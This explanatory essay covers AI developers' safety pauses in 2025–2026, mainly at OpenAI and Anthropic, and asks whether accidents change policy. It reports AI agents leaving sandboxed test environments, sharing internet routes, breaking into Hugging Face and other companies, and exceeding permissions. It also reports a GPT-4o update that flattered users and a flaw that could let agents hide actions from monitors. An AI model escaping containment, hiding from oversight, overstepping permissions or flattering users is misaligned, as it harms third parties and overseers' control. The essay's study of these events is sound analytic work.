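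In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development, and companies endorsed it. The signatories knew the technology and worked for the people who could slow it down, but endorsing a letter requires little of a company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave other reasons for the pauses it made that summer, citing its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and rapid progress in its own research. It did not mention the letter, though pressure from staff may have made a pause easier to agree on.

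Dario Amodei of Anthropic, unlike most people who warn about AI, could act on his own warning. In January 2026 he published an essay on dangers including bioterrorism and AI systems beyond human control, and proposed starting with laws requiring companies to be open about risks. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called such proposals too timid for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years.

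In September, Amodei went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He described much the same dangers as in January, but the first reason he gave for changing his mind was that AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. New evidence therefore seems to have moved him more than a new argument did. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. At the end of November, eleven weeks after the essay, it announced a delay in training.

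### Test results

Companies have sometimes delayed a release because their own staff were worried. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the nearly finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were about to release their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg.

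The laboratory director in the earlier example should do the same after one warning and pay for a second opinion before deciding. This took Anthropic only a few days, so the case does not show what Amodei would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger and the repair had taken six months.

OpenAI overrode a weaker warning two months later. Before it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good and users in a trial preferred it, and OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people and agreed with bad ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

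In its account the following month, OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision and that it had no test for flattery before release. Like Roger Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a judgement they could not quantify, and the people in charge trusted the numbers they had. OpenAI said it would let such judgements block future releases even when the measurements looked good. Withdrawing the update was easy because the previous version still worked and OpenAI could restore it on its own computers within about a day.

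In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in years to allow more safety tests, explaining that a company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it. He had already postponed the release by a month and this time gave no new date, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report on the announcement. OpenAI published the model in August.

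The promise about testers' judgements faced a harder test in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This time OpenAI acted on the objections before the model reached the public, although by then it had received months of bad publicity over models that exceeded their permissions.

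Shelving a release protects customers, but it does less to prevent the kind of accident that had caused most of the alarm that year, because those accidents happened while companies were training and testing models that the public could not yet use.

OpenAI had seen this problem in a model it was using internally. It said in July that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. The company restored limited access for its staff with additional controls. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks, and it later adjusted the controls because the first version had been deliberately conservative.

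### The July intrusion

OpenAI had at least one clear warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 4 July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests had crashed an internal server by overloading it. They had also found unintended ways to reach the internet and were sharing them on an improvised message board.

According to OpenAI, its security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed one of the routes, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which also erased the board. The tests then resumed. About a week later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

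The first response was a quick, competent repair, but it treated the agents' behaviour mainly as a server fault. The agents went back to work in an environment they could still get out of in other ways.

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped much more of its work. It suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. The largest restarted on 28 August.

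OpenAI said the pause did not halt all research. Headlines about a company halting development can therefore be misleading, even when they repeat an announcement fairly closely.

Some of the changes lasted longer than the pause. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof of harm. Only OpenAI can see how often staff follow this rule. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

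### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The timing suggests that the incidents caused the pause.

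OpenAI gave a different cause and an earlier date in its statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and got out of its "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI paused training to strengthen the barriers and resumed on 1 October. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

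OpenAI used the time to have its own AI agents look for ways to reach the internet from its training systems. After July it had cut most of the connections between those systems and the internet but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

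The ban on live internet access during training has lasted longer than either pause. OpenAI had built the offline world before 20 September, so the pause strengthened an existing rule that had failed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the rule will stay in place until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not say which improvements would be enough.

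OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It explained those safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, three weeks after training restarted, so outsiders could not have objected to the evidence before the company acted on it.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes. The article does not say whether anyone independent had checked the separate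 repairs OpenAI made during the pause.

### One Anthropic delay or two

Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning after its models broke out of test environments. It has also twice reported delaying pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Both reports may describe the same delay.

Anthropic first reported a delay in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the company had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. In the second report, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

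The two delays are probably the same one. Both concern the pre-training of the next frontier model, and six weeks is more than a month. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) also lists protecting the weights as a purpose of the second. By 30 November Amodei was already crediting the delay with results, including fixes for more than 18,000 security problems, so the decision must have been made some weeks earlier.

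The dates leave some doubt about whether there was one delay or two. Anthropic filed its documents before its shares began trading on 19 November. If it meant that a full month of delay had already passed by then, that delay must have begun before November and would be separate from the one Amodei announced. Neither the reports of the filing nor those of the announcement connect the two, so it is safer to count only one.

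Amodei said that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. If so, it was the only long pause by a developer that year without an accident of its own as the immediate cause. But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, and its rivals had similar incidents. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

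WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed for 46 weeks instead of 52 would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as it had the year before. The comparison is rough because a delay in pre-training does not stop all other progress, but it suggests that a six-week delay slows the company much less than AI has sped it up.

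In the same announcement, Anthropic said it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security research if it judges this safe. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it is used to help build its successor.

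Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own wait is only 16% to 23% as long. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei can defend the shorter wait with the same argument about rivals, much as an employer who wants a higher minimum wage may reasonably decline to pay it alone. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

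### Halting and repairing

| Warning | What stopped | For how long | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing that a developer attributed to the letter | – | Developers' public announcements |
| Staff concern about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | The release | Nearly a week | Bloomberg, in Infobae |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, April 2025 | Nothing until users complained, then the update | Permanently for that version | OpenAI |
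| Server failure, July 2026 | Some cybersecurity tests | Days | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Some training and research | Two weeks for one kind of training, longer for other work | OpenAI |
| Escape from the offline world, September 2026 | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | ETV Bharat, quoting OpenAI |
| Concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The planned release | No new date given | KTVU |
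| No single incident, according to Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The start of pre-training | At least six weeks | Mynavi News, from Amodei's essay |

Most of these stops gave a company time to repair something before it resumed the same work. If the hazard was a badly configured network, 11 days may have been enough to fix it, and a longer pause would have wasted time.

But a configuration error is dangerous only because the models try to exploit it. Fixing the error doesn't stop them from trying, and so far the companies have found new weaknesses each time they looked. OpenAI acknowledged this in part when it began to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended throughout training, and it said it expected to pause again. Repairing one flaw after another works well for ordinary software because customers can usually survive the undiscovered flaws.

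Almost everything in the table also comes from the companies, including what they stopped, for how long and why, and they do not always volunteer it. KTVU notes that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A company that heard a warning and carried on without an accident would seldom have reason to report it.

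### What the companies had to gain

Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. In June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeated the charge. Anthropic's suggestion depended on other developers agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the agreement, so it did not commit the company to anything at the time.

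Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, but buyers may have been reacting to how capable Claude had become rather than rewarding caution. Amodei's essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, though companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents.

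There is better evidence that caution can be expensive. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, although it also earned the company a reputation for safety that later proved useful. Amodei thinks he was probably right but told the magazine it was "not totally clear-cut".

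The marketing explanation fits OpenAI's pauses badly, since they followed embarrassing accidents that harmed other organisations. A simpler commercial explanation is that OpenAI had an interest in fixing the problem, because further break-ins would have brought lawsuits and regulation. Anthropic likewise protected its most valuable property when it delayed training to guard its weights. Both companies may sincerely have wanted to prevent harm, but a selfish company would also have had reason to heed these warnings. They would face a harder test if they were warned that a secure, popular and profitable model might still be too dangerous to build.

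Other critics accept that the companies are sincere but think they are doing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

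Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also hopes that other companies will copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the technical problem is. If Amodei is right, a series of short delays to improve safeguards could be enough, but on Lifland's view those delays would use up time that governments need to reach an agreement.

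### Whether alarming events change policy

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a frightening but survivable AI accident would probably do little to persuade the world to act, though many people who worry about AI have hoped it would. His example was gain-of-function research that makes viruses more dangerous. Governments still had not banned it, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people and a laboratory accident was a plausible but disputed explanation.

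This research should be easier to stop than AI because relatively few laboratories do it and no large industry depends on it. If a pandemic could not stop it, a smaller accident seems unlikely to stop companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

The opposing view is that governments do act after a disaster when its cause is clear and someone has a proposal ready. After the thalidomide disaster, the United States passed a drug bill that had nearly failed. By this reasoning, COVID-19 was a poor test because nobody could establish where the virus came from. The cause is much harder to dispute when an AI company traces a break-in to its own agents.

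Soares's example looks weaker now than it did in 2022. The American funding suspension of 2025 and the prohibition of 2026 came from an administration that favoured the laboratory explanation, so the pandemic probably helped to change policy, even without proof of its origin. But the change took more than five years. At the pace of AI development, a response that slow would come too late, after developers had built many more models.

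The AI incidents of 2026 affected developers more quickly than Soares's argument would lead one to expect. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after it learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and that autumn the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. Three years earlier, a letter signed by some of the field's best-known researchers had no comparable effect. The incidents gave the companies evidence about their own systems and specific problems to fix.

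The federal government did much less. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead. He agreed with China to share information about AI dangers, but the White House accord with the companies was only voluntary.

That fits Soares's prediction so far, but it is early to judge. Congress passed a new drug law 11 months after German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, and by December 2026 only five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion. Thalidomide had also injured thousands of children, while no deaths had been reported from the AI break-ins.
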